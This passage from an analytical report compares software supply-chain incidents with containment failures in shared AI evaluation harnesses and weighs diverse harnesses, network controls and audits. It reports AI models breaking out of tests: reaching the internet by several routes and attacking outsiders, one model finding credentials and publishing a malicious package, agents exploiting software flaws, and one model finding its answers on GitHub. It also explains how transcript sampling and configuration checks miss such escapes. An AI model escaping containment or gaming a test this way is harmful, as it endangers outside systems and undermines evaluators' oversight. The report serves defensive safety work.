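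That is a defensible choice for an archive, but someone who builds on such an image gets the backdoor without having made that choice, and may never learn that anyone made it. Epoch AI's decision to keep its SWE-bench images identical to the originals had a similar effect on people who later used them.

### The CrowdStrike outage and an update without an attacker

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it sent customers a small file of new detection settings, and machines that loaded the file crashed. The settings required 21 values, but the software supplied only 20, and CrowdStrike's checking program missed the mismatch because of a bug. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. This was less than 1% of Windows machines, but the disruption was severe because the product's heavy users included airlines, hospitals and banks.

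CrowdStrike repaired the shared component after 78 minutes by withdrawing the file, but recovering from its failure was a separate and much longer task. The withdrawal protected machines that hadn't yet loaded the file. Machines that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction, though, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. It took ten days for about 99% of the usual number of machines to come back online.

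The file also bypassed precautions that CrowdStrike and its customers already had. CrowdStrike released new program code in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But detection settings went to everyone at once because customers needed them quickly, so computers crashed even at customers that had chosen to delay their upgrades. A contractor has the same gap if it reviews every change to its code but lets staff alter network rules in a few minutes before a job.

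### LiteLLM, Mercor and the AI developers

The case closest to AI development involved LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program call models from many providers in the same way. Its maintainers automatically checked their code with Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. Attackers compromised Trivy and obtained a credential for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March 2026, they used it to upload two malicious versions of the library to PyPI. These versions collected passwords and access keys from machines that installed them.

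According to PyPI's incident report, the first warning came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and administrators blocked the packages 1 hour 12 minutes later, for a total of 2 hours 31 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a total of about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI runs the registry and publishes a breakdown. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads, while InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports over 40,000, which may cover only part of the period.

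The number of downloads is a poor measure of the number of victims, because one automated system can download a package many times. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK that 2,500 organisations and 430,000 automated build pipelines were exposed. CloudSEK describes these numbers as reconstructed exposure and says they need independent verification.

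As with XZ Utils, the discovery owed a lot to luck. The malware had a bug that crashed machines, and the security company Trend Micro argues that nobody would have noticed the malware without the crashes.

One of the companies affected was Mercor, which recruits experts such as doctors and lawyers to help AI developers train their models. Mercor supplies training data, so this was not an evaluation harness failure, but like Irregular, it supplies several competing developers. In April, Nolan (2026) listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Dina (2026) also names Google in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

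Mercor was the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that it was a victim of the campaign, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) states that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. Removing a malicious package doesn't cancel the credentials it has already stolen. The packages were on PyPI for about two and a half hours, but the intruder had access to Mercor's systems for up to six days.

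The evidence is much weaker for Mercor's customers. In a June statement, Mercor (2026) said the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers work on their own platforms. It said it had given each customer its own findings, but it did not name any of them. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken hundreds of gigabytes, while the SANS centre reports a claim of about four terabytes. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the stolen data included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

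It is unclear whether Meta stopped working with Mercor. According to the headline of Dina's July article, the breach "cost it Meta", but Mercor had written two weeks earlier that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. Even if Meta left, that wouldn't show that Meta lost any data.

In April, a group of outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group combined that member's credentials with details from the Mercor breach to locate the model. Fortune (2026) reported that these details concerned Anthropic's past practices. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, and it saw no sign that its own systems were affected. It did not confirm that Mercor's data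 had played a part.

The chain is well established from Trivy to LiteLLM and from LiteLLM to Mercor. Beyond Mercor, the evidence consists of anonymous sources and claims by criminals, and no AI developer confirms in these accounts that it lost data. The companies that installed the malicious versions suffered a common-mode failure, because they all had the same defective component and blocking it sooner would have protected them all. If the reports about Mercor's customers are right, the failure also affected developers that may never have installed LiteLLM.

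### What the usual defences would have done about a network setting

These incidents led security teams to adopt or strengthen several defences, most of which check whether software is what its makers meant to publish. At Irregular, however, the isolation controls had not been configured, and nobody had tampered with the software.

The defence most closely associated with Log4Shell is the component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a product. The Board recommended better tools for making these inventories. A correct inventory of the test machines' software would not have caught Irregular's mistake, because it would not have shown that the machines were online. An inventory of suppliers would have been more useful after the discovery, because a developer could have used it to find which of its past tests had run in the affected environment.

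**Signed builds.** A digital signature lets users check that a package came from its publisher and that nobody has altered it since. LiteLLM began signing its container images after the March attack. In October, attackers got around this protection by taking over the release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to an access key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. Staff noticed and removed the file containing the key, but nobody revoked the key.

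LiteLLM required two engineers to start and approve a release, and the attackers had two engineers' credentials. To publish more often, LiteLLM had earlier that week relaxed a stricter rule requiring approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office. Wang adds that the attackers had enough access to remove the rule themselves. The project's own system then built and signed the malicious release. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), users downloaded it about 49,000 times, though no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach by late October.

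A signature would have been even less help with Irregular's setting, because Irregular would have signed the environment in good faith and the signature would have been valid.

**Reproducible builds** go further by ensuring that anyone who starts from the same source code gets an identical package, so outsiders can check a published package against its public source. This could have exposed both LiteLLM attacks, because neither malicious package came from the project's official code. It could also have exposed part of the XZ Utils backdoor, which was in the packaged release but not in the public repository. But if the source for a test environment contained a wrong network setting, every rebuild would repeat the mistake, and the match would give false reassurance.

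Pinning keeps a system on chosen releases. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations in March took the newest version automatically. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected by the March attack because its components were pinned. Pinning a network setting helps only if someone has checked it first. It can prevent accidental changes, but it doesn't correct an unchecked mistake like Irregular's.

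PyPI also recommends waiting before installing anything new, for example by refusing packages less than three days old. This would have helped much more in some incidents than in others.

| Incident | Time before discovery | Time from discovery to repair | Would a three-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell | More than eight years | 16 days | No |
| XZ Utils | About five weeks | Days, but years for some images | No |
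| CrowdStrike | Minutes | File withdrawn 78 minutes after release | Yes, but customers could not delay settings |
| LiteLLM, March | 1 hour 19 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October | About 1 hour 20 minutes | Under half an hour on PyPI, longer for container images | Yes |
| Irregular's network setting | About six months | Same day | No |

Waiting protects against flaws that somebody finds quickly. Crashes and mass credential theft attract attention, but an open connection that no model has used does not. In this respect, Irregular's flaw was more like XZ Utils and Log4Shell, although it was far simpler than either.

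**Staged updates** go to a small group first and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike extended this practice to its detection settings after the outage. Had it done so earlier, it would presumably have stopped the July file after the first few machines crashed. A contractor could likewise try a new environment with one customer before the others. This helps only if the problem appears in the first stage. If 1 in 10,000 runs leads to a breach, the upper end of the rate Irregular gives, a first stage of 100 runs has only about a 1% chance of producing one.

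A connection test before the first run would catch the wrong setting even without staging. Staging would still be useful, because a flaw that the test missed would reach one developer before the others.

These defences, as ordinarily used, probably would not have caught the setting. They still belong in a harness, because harnesses also contain packages and images that attackers could compromise. But a developer that asks a contractor only for signed software and a list of components could receive both and still have its model tested on a machine connected to the internet.

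### Where the comparison fails

Popular software has many users who might notice a fault. PyPI received 13 reports about the malicious LiteLLM versions within hours, and Freund was one of very many people who could have noticed the slow logins. A contractor's private environment may have only a handful of customers, and they don't usually see its network settings. Waiting for others to find problems makes little sense in so small a group, because nobody tests the environment if every customer waits.

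A small group has advantages too. A contractor knows its customers and can call each of them, which Log4j's maintainers couldn't do because they didn't know who used it. The contractor may also run the only copy of the environment, so one correction protects everyone. Irregular says it fixed its setting in a day, whereas Log4j users may still be replacing old copies in the 2030s. But people copy benchmarks and container images freely, so repairs to those can be as slow as repairs to XZ Utils.

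Another difference is that a wrong setting has no version number. A vulnerable release of Log4j needs attention wherever it appears, and a security team can search for it by name. An open internet connection is a containment flaw in one test and a deliberate choice in another, as it was at AISI. A scanner can detect the open connection, but it can flag it as a mistake only if someone has recorded what the machine was supposed to reach. The agreement between Irregular and its customers was unclear on that point.

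The most important difference between a shared harness and other shared software is that the model being tested may itself find and exploit a flaw, so no outside attacker is needed. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence that attackers had used Log4Shell in the years before an Alibaba engineer reported it. A flaw in a harness for cybersecurity tests is much less likely to go unexploited, because the agent's task is to attack, and OpenAI's agents did find previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. A new model may find, in its first runs, a weakness that earlier models missed for months.

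A model being tested can also spread harm through the supply chain. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI reached far fewer systems than the LiteLLM attacks, but it spread the same way. The incident began with a network setting that no inventory or signature check would have flagged.

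## Whether different harnesses would fail independently

If one flaw can reach every developer that uses a harness, using different harnesses looks like an obvious remedy. The argument for it has four premises:

1. AI developers share components of their harnesses.
2. Developers that share a component also share its flaws.
3. Different components would have different flaws.
4. The gain from using different components exceeds the cost.

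The benchmarks and incidents already described support the claims about sharing for at least some components. It is less certain that different components have different flaws, or that the benefits of using different components outweigh the drawbacks. Software engineers began testing the first claim in the 1980s, and security specialists have argued about both since 2003.

### The monoculture debate

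In September 2003, seven security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a paper against the world's dependence on Microsoft Windows. It argued that nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities, so someone writing a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) didn't need to guess much about its targets. The paper called this a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. Geer later wrote in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest had probably used the word first, in 1997.

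The paper distinguishes redundancy from diversification. A spare computer protects against random faults, but if it has the same vulnerability as the main one, an attack that can reach both will disable both. Only a different kind of computer helps against such an attack. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. They thought this limit would remove the monoculture risk. That seems too optimistic, because a single attack could still disable half the machines.

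Critics replied that there weren't enough alternatives. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation with ten unrelated operating systems would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but doubted that anyone could find more than three. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, made a similar point in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), on his blog Schneier on Security. He argued that two operating systems are little better than one when compared with the hundreds of varieties that make potatoes resilient.

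Other objections concerned cost and attention. RedMonk's *Monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out that staff who run two systems have to watch for vulnerabilities in both. Schneier argued that one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert administrators. According to Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, companies choose monocultures mainly because one system is cheaper to maintain and to train staff on.

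These objections are mostly about diversity inside one organisation. Four AI developers could each run a different harness, so none would have to monitor two. The objection about expertise still applies, because four harnesses need four capable teams. The shortage of alternatives matters less for four developers than for millions of computers, since even two different harnesses would prevent one flaw from affecting all four developers.

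Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, in *Application Communities*, even treat monoculture as a resource. They propose that identical copies of a program monitor themselves for flaws and attacks and alert the other copies to any they find. This would work for a shared harness only if its customers told one another about the problems they found.

### Wrong settings and flaws in code

The US Air Force took the opposite course from the one that Geer and colleagues recommended. By 2007 it was requiring new desktop computers to run almost identical software, and it asked for advice on the risks. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported the conclusions of a workshop with 18 speakers. They sorted attacks by the kind of mistake that makes them possible:

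- A configuration attack exploits a mistake by the administrator or user who set up the system.
- A technology attack exploits an error in the software's code or design.
- A trust attack exploits a wrong assumption about which people or machines are trustworthy.

The workshop's participants concluded that a monoculture defends well against configuration attacks. Experts can carefully prepare one configuration and lock it, whereas among many differently configured machines at least one is likely to be misconfigured. A monoculture does harm in technology attacks, because one error in the code exposes every machine. Against these attacks, the participants recommended artificial diversity, in which a tool randomly rearranges details such as a program's layout in memory. An attack that depends on those details then usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it.

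The workshop had no data on how common configuration errors were, so its advice to the Air Force depended on the participants' belief that these errors were the main problem. The few AI testing incidents of 2026 with reasonably clear causes fit that belief. Irregular's open connection and the Kimi K3 case both resulted from wrong settings. OpenAI's agents exploited errors in Artifactory's code, and AISI trusted agents to behave well on the open internet. The Irregular case also shows that a shared configuration is safer only if someone prepares it carefully.

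The Air Force also had more reason than AI developers do to fear even one badly configured machine. Birman and Schneider warn that an attacker who takes over one machine may use it to take over the whole network around it, whereas an open connection in one developer's harness doesn't open one in any other developer's harness.

Diversity therefore offers some protection against wrong settings. It doesn't reduce the number of mistakes, and may well increase it, but it keeps one person's mistake from reaching every developer. This protection depends on developers making their mistakes independently. An easily overlooked default, such as Inspect's rule that a custom network configuration replaces the offline one, could lead several teams to make the same mistake.

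### Operating systems that share code

Operating systems are the classic case for diversity. In *Diversity as a Defense Strategy in Information Systems*, Bain, Faatz and colleagues examine whether the record of past attacks supports diversity as a defence. They begin by observing that a handful of systems run on the vast majority of computers, so attackers can reuse a single exploit against a great many machines.

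Whether systems fail independently depends partly on how different they are. Bradner's 10% assumes that the ten vendors share no code, but real vendors do. RedMonk gives the example of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins that most versions of Linux include. XZ Utils is another example. An organisation that runs three versions of Linux may have the same flaw on all its machines. Test machines that start from different container images may also have a flaw in common if they share one host's kernel.

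Many cybersecurity tests give the agent a machine running the same operating system, Kali Linux, which comes with hacking tools. Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation*, part of the documentation for an add-on to Inspect, reports that a change in Kali once made many of these tests impossible to solve. This was a scoring flaw, since an agent that fails an impossible task looks less capable than it is. A test suite that used several operating systems would have lost fewer tasks. But regularly checking that every task is still solvable, as Inspect Cyber recommends, takes less work and catches the problem whichever system causes it.

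Identical systems don't always fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. This setup survived 82% of software failures because many faults appear only when a computer is in a particular state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. A harness flaw that needs a rare sequence of events might likewise affect one developer and not another. But an open network connection is present in every state, so a second copy of the same environment gives no protection against it.

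### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming was based on the premise that different components have different flaws. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The finished versions run side by side and the system uses the majority's output, so a mistake in one version does no harm if most of the others are right. Early analyses assumed that versions written independently would also fail independently.

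In a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on one million further cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

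The versions were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the cases. But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. In two cases, eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

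They found 45 faults, roughly half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A shared background doesn't easily explain the overlap, because the common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and his or her program still shared several faults with those of other participants.

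Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary testing tend to catch unusual mistakes, so a disproportionate share of the mistakes that survive are ones many people make. If this explanation is right, harnesses might fail less often as their developers improve them, but a larger share of the remaining flaws would be common to several harnesses.

The programs in the experiment had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson note that many faults in large systems arise where components connect, which a small program can't show. Containment depends heavily on such connections, for example between the container, the network rules and the package source. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how often separate harnesses would share a flaw, but it does show that keeping teams apart isn't enough to make their failures independent.

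### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six teams had each written the same flight-control program in a different language. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

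Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they call one of Avizienis's statements "truly outrageous". They mainly argue that researchers should measure how often versions fail together rather than count identical faults, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published its failure rates. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) further examined how different faults cause versions to fail together.

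Knight and Leveson also objected that the UCLA specification dictated much of the design. It was 64 pages long and specified many of the algorithms, so in their view the six programs were nearly the same program in different languages. Their own specification described only what the program had to do.

The evidence on independence favours Knight and Leveson. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a larger experiment, sponsored by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities. The experiment used a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part, but it also found that the versions did not fail independently. The critics may still be right that a better process would reduce the overlap, but Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled experiment that had tested this. Michael Lyu, another critic, later repeated this kind of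 work. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic.

Diversity reduced failures substantially, though the dispute can obscure this. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, the average probability of failure was 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a group of three that voted, about 18 times lower. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced the average from 0.006 to 0.0002. Both reductions would have been far larger if the versions had failed independently. In the 1986 experiment, the individual failure rates imply that a group of three independent versions would fail about one time in a million, and the real groups failed more than 30 times as often.

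Experience in industry is harder to interpret. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure that investigators had traced to a software design fault in such a system. But they found too little public data to say whether manufacturers could have made these systems as reliable by spending the money another way.

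### Why separate teams fail in the same places

A simple model explains why programs can fail on the same inputs even when their programmers never communicate. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagine a large population of programmers who could each write a version of a program. For any input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those versions that fail on x, which can be thought of as the input's difficulty.

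Pick one version at random and it fails on x with probability θ(x). Pick a second version separately and the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

Pr(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence would give only the squared mean. The variance is never negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They match that prediction only if every input is equally difficult, which is implausible for real software.

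Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, and a version fails on them with probability 0.001. The other 10% are hard, and a version fails on them with probability 0.1. The mean failure probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109. Under independence, two versions would both fail with probability 0.0109², or about 0.00012. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1², or about 0.0010, more than eight times as high. Four versions would all fail with probability 0.00001, about 700 times the figure under independence.

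Intuitively, if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

A harness's inputs are the situations that arise in tests. Some are easy to contain, such as a task in which the agent needs nothing from a network. Others are hard for every team, such as a task in which the agent has to install software from a public registry but must not upload anything to it, or a long exercise in which the agent can change the network it is working on. Four good teams could build four harnesses with no shared code and still have most of their failures in these hard situations. More capable models probably make this worse, because they can cause failures in difficult situations that the harnesses used to handle.

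The model describes averages over many possible versions, so a particular pair can do better or worse. It also requires knowing how difficulty varies. Eckhardt and Lee had little evidence about this for real programs, and there is none for harnesses.

Using language models to write harnesses may weaken independence further. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing programs, and that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. A developer could now obtain a second harness for much less. But if several developers used the same language model, their harnesses could repeat that model's typical mistakes, even if the developers had never communicated.

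### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the versions come from the same population of programmers, working in the same range of ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider what happens when teams have to use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under methods A and B, then

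Pr(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than independent versions would. In the earlier example, if the hard 10% of inputs for method A don't overlap with the hard 10% for method B, the probability that both versions fail is about 0.00002, compared with 0.00012 under independence and 0.0010 when both teams use the same method.

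Littlewood and Miller present this as a theoretical possibility, and real methods probably share many of their hard inputs. Still, the result suggests that a second harness should use a different method from the first. Two teams that build on Inspect, use the same container software and restrict traffic with a list of permitted sites are using the same method, even if they work for different companies. A team that runs the agent in a virtual machine with no network connection, and installs the necessary software in the image beforehand, is using a different one. That team also faces different hard situations, since it may struggle to supply everything a task needs but doesn't have to distinguish a harmless download from a harmful upload.

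### Three arrangements for AI testing

Four developers using four different harnesses have no equivalent of voting. If one harness leaks, the three sound ones don't stop the model that got out. Using different harnesses at different developers therefore reduces only the chance of many breaches at once. Different barriers around the same test give more protection, because a model has to get past all of them. So it matters where developers place the diversity, and there are three main possibilities.

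**Separate harnesses.** Each developer builds or buys its own.

Developers can divide their testing among several outside firms, but the supply of such firms is limited. 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on CNBC, quotes an industry executive who names Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among the few organisations with the skills for such tests. METR and Apollo Research both use Inspect, so a developer that moved from one to the other would change contractors but keep the same framework.

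The developers could keep the shared harness but each add their own outbound network control, which the contractor must not be able to change. For example, the contractor could run its environment inside each developer's cloud account.

Suppose each harness fails to seal a test with probability 0.1, each added control fails with probability 0.1, and all these failures are independent. A developer is exposed if no working barrier separates its models from the internet.

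| Arrangement for four developers | At least one exposed | All four exposed | Expected number exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared harness | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Four separate harnesses | 0.34 | 0.0001 | 0.4 |
| Two contractors, with two developers each | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| One shared harness, with four separate controls | 0.034 | 0.00001 | 0.04 |
| One shared harness, with four controls from one template | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

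Separate controls reduce the chance that all four developers are exposed from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.1⁴, or 0.00001. They also reduce the expected number exposed to a tenth of what it was, which neither separate harnesses nor several contractors do. They do better partly because they add a second barrier, which a developer with its own harness could also add. But a network control is much simpler than a harness, so it is probably the easier way to get most of the protection.

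The row for two contractors assumes that each developer hires only one of them. If all four hire both for variety, a flaw at either contractor exposes everyone, and the chance that all four are exposed rises to 0.19, almost double the figure for a single shared harness. Each flawed environment would then host only some of each developer's tests, so it should cause fewer breaches, but each developer would still be exposed to flaws at two contractors instead of one.

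The last row shows what happens if the developers copy their controls from one template. If the template is wrong, all four controls are wrong, so the chance that everyone is exposed is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, which is a thousand times the figure for controls that fail independently. The second barrier still helps, but the developers lose the benefit of having four different controls. If the template comes from the contractor and repeats the mistake in the contractor's harness, the added controls fail when the developers need them, and the figure returns to 0.1.

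This kind of copying could realistically happen. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that Irregular is working with others in the industry on new standards, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company is writing a white paper on isolation controls. Good guidance would probably prevent many mistakes, but Birman and Schneider warned that standards are a monoculture too. A standard that states what a control must achieve and lets each developer work out the settings would keep harnesses more independent than one that supplies a file to copy.

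Even controls that nobody copied would not be fully independent, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee give. Suppose that one environment in ten is hard to seal, so that each barrier around it fails with probability 0.55, compared with 0.05 for barriers around the others. The average failure probability is still 0.1, but the chance that all four developers are exposed rises to about 0.005, 500 times the figure in the table. The expected number exposed is 0.13, so the added controls still prevent about two thirds of the exposures. The case for a second barrier therefore depends little on independence, unlike the very small probabilities in the table.

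A developer's own control can also reveal a misunderstanding, an advantage not included in the numbers. Anthropic believed the tests were offline. If it had set a control to match that belief, the control would have blocked Irregular's open connection, and an unexpected blocked connection in the logs could have revealed the mistake. The control would have had to cover every machine in the exercise, because some of the models got online through their targets.

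The arrangement helps much less when a test is meant to use the internet. Each developer's control would then have to let some traffic through and block the rest, and separate teams tend to make the same mistakes on hard problems like this.

### What separate harnesses cost

If four developers each use their own harness, each harness receives less scrutiny than a shared one would. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses, its owner needs to see about 46,000 uses without a failure. If each developer runs 5,000 tests a month, a shared harness would pass that number in the third month. A harness with one user would need more than nine months, and any significant change to it would restart the count. The calculation also assumes that later uses resemble the tests, so a much more capable model would undermine the evidence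 for both shared and separate harnesses.

Expertise is scarce for the same reason contractors are. A developer that takes its best containment engineers off a shared harness to build its own could leave both harnesses worse than the original one. An outbound control needs fewer specialists, though someone still has to maintain its list of permitted addresses. Staff will be tempted to switch the control off when it blocks something a task needs and the job has to finish within two or three days.

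Keeping teams separate can also cause mistakes. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777, although it did use diverse processors. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it feared that separating the teams would restrict conversation between software and system engineers, which is an important way to find errors in the requirements. The disagreement between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access was an error in the requirements. Developers and contractors should therefore discuss at length what a test may reach, even if they write their network rules separately.

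Finally, results from different harnesses are hard to compare, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's differing scores for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench showed. Governments and customers who want to know which model is more dangerous need tests that differ as little as possible.

Developers could avoid most of this difficulty by sharing the parts of a harness that determine the score and separately owning the outbound control, which keeps the model away from everyone else's computers. Comparable scores require the same tasks, tools, time limits and scoring programs, but not the same outbound control, as long as each control lets through whatever the task legitimately needs.

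## How a shared harness can be audited

Regardless of who owns the outbound control, someone has to check three things about the equipment that developers share. In a design audit, the auditor reads the plan for a test and judges whether it would contain the model if everyone followed it. In an environment check, the auditor tests whether the running machines match the plan. In a run review, the auditor searches the records of past tests for cases where a model got out.

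A harness can pass one of these and fail another. In AISI's July test, the environment matched its design, but the design was flawed because it intentionally gave agents internet access without settling what they could do with it. On 7 July, less than three weeks before that test began, AISI had published an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to search their own research platform for misconfigurations. Even a perfect search of that kind would not have flagged the internet connection, because it was intentional.

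At Irregular, the machines didn't match what at least one customer thought the plan was.

### Why a written statement was no protection

Anthropic believed its models had no internet access and told them so in their prompts. Whoever writes such a prompt relies on the same belief that an auditor is supposed to check, so finding the claim in both a plan and a prompt doesn't make it more likely to be true.

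Anthropic was already working to improve its security at the time. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it began a company-wide effort in April that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, but the breaches happened in Irregular's environment, which that default didn't cover. The effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

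An auditor might also have struggled to decide which plan to check the machines against. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. If Irregular's specification allowed some internet access, the same machine would have passed an audit based on that specification and failed one based on Anthropic's prompts. An environment check therefore needs both sides to agree on a single statement of what each machine may reach. Irregular says it plans a clearer process for agreeing with its customers on each exercise's setup and assumptions.

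Automated checks can have the same weakness if they read an environment's settings without testing whether they work. LatticeFlow AI's *Egress Control (Claude Managed Agent)* describes a check that gives an environment a score of 1 if its settings limit outbound traffic to a list of approved destinations, and 0 if they don't. The company says the check does not verify that the limit works. The check would presumably also have given a 1 to the sandbox in which Kimi K3 found its answers, since that sandbox had such a list, which included GitHub. Checks like this take little effort and are worth including in a design audit. METR's Hawk goes further and will not run a configuration file that connects one machine to the network and leaves another's network setting blank, which guards against an easily overlooked default.

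### How many transcripts an auditor has to read

Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 leads to a breach, the upper end of the rate that Irregular gives. If an auditor reads n transcripts chosen at random, the probability that at least one of them contains a breach is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

If 1 in 10,000 transcripts contains a breach, an auditor who reads 1,000 at random has about a 9.5% chance of finding one. A 95% chance requires reading about 30,000. At ten minutes each, this would take 5,000 hours, and ten minutes is not long for a transcript with hundreds of turns in which the breach usually comes late.

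In its July review, Anthropic found an even lower rate of breaches, six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, an auditor would have to read about 70,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach.

A clean sample is therefore weak evidence. An auditor who reads 1,000 transcripts and finds no breach can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000 lead to one. That limit is 30 times the rate in the example.

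All this assumes that the reader recognises every breach. A reader who recognises only half of them needs to read about 60,000 transcripts instead of 30,000. Such misses are plausible, since Irregular found it hard to pick out harmful actions in its logs. Automated readers can also raise too many false alarms. If one run in 10,000 contains a breach, a program that catches every breach but also flags 1% of harmless runs will raise about 100 false alarms for each real breach.

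Auditors are more likely to discover an open connection if they look for any exchange with an outside address, because harmless exchanges are more common than breaches and reveal the connection just as well. If 1 run in 100 contains such an exchange, an auditor who reads about 300 random transcripts has a 95% chance of finding one. Reading the longest runs first should also help.

But reading transcripts can reveal only breaches that happened. At Irregular's rate, most jobs of 3,000 runs would contain none. An auditor could read every transcript from such a job and correctly report that no model had attacked an outsider, even though the machines had internet access throughout.

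### Testing the machines directly

A tester can check directly whether a harness's test machines can reach the internet, even if no model has misbehaved. The tester starts a test machine, tries to reach an outside address from it, and sees whether an answer comes back. If the machine has an open connection to the internet, one attempt is enough to find it, and the check takes seconds.

Such a test covers only the routes the tester tries. Anthropic's models got online by three routes, and a test from the agent's own machine would have found only the direct connection. The tester would have had to repeat the test from every machine in the exercise to find the route through the target machines. An ordinary connection test would not have tried the credentials that Claude Mythos 5 found. A sandbox test also does not cover web search and other tools that a model's provider runs on its own servers.

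The result also goes out of date. Staff can change a setting between the check and the run, and machines can shut down or change addresses during a day-long run. Irregular points out that a fictional company name can later become real, because people register new domains all the time. It now wants to recheck names before each run.

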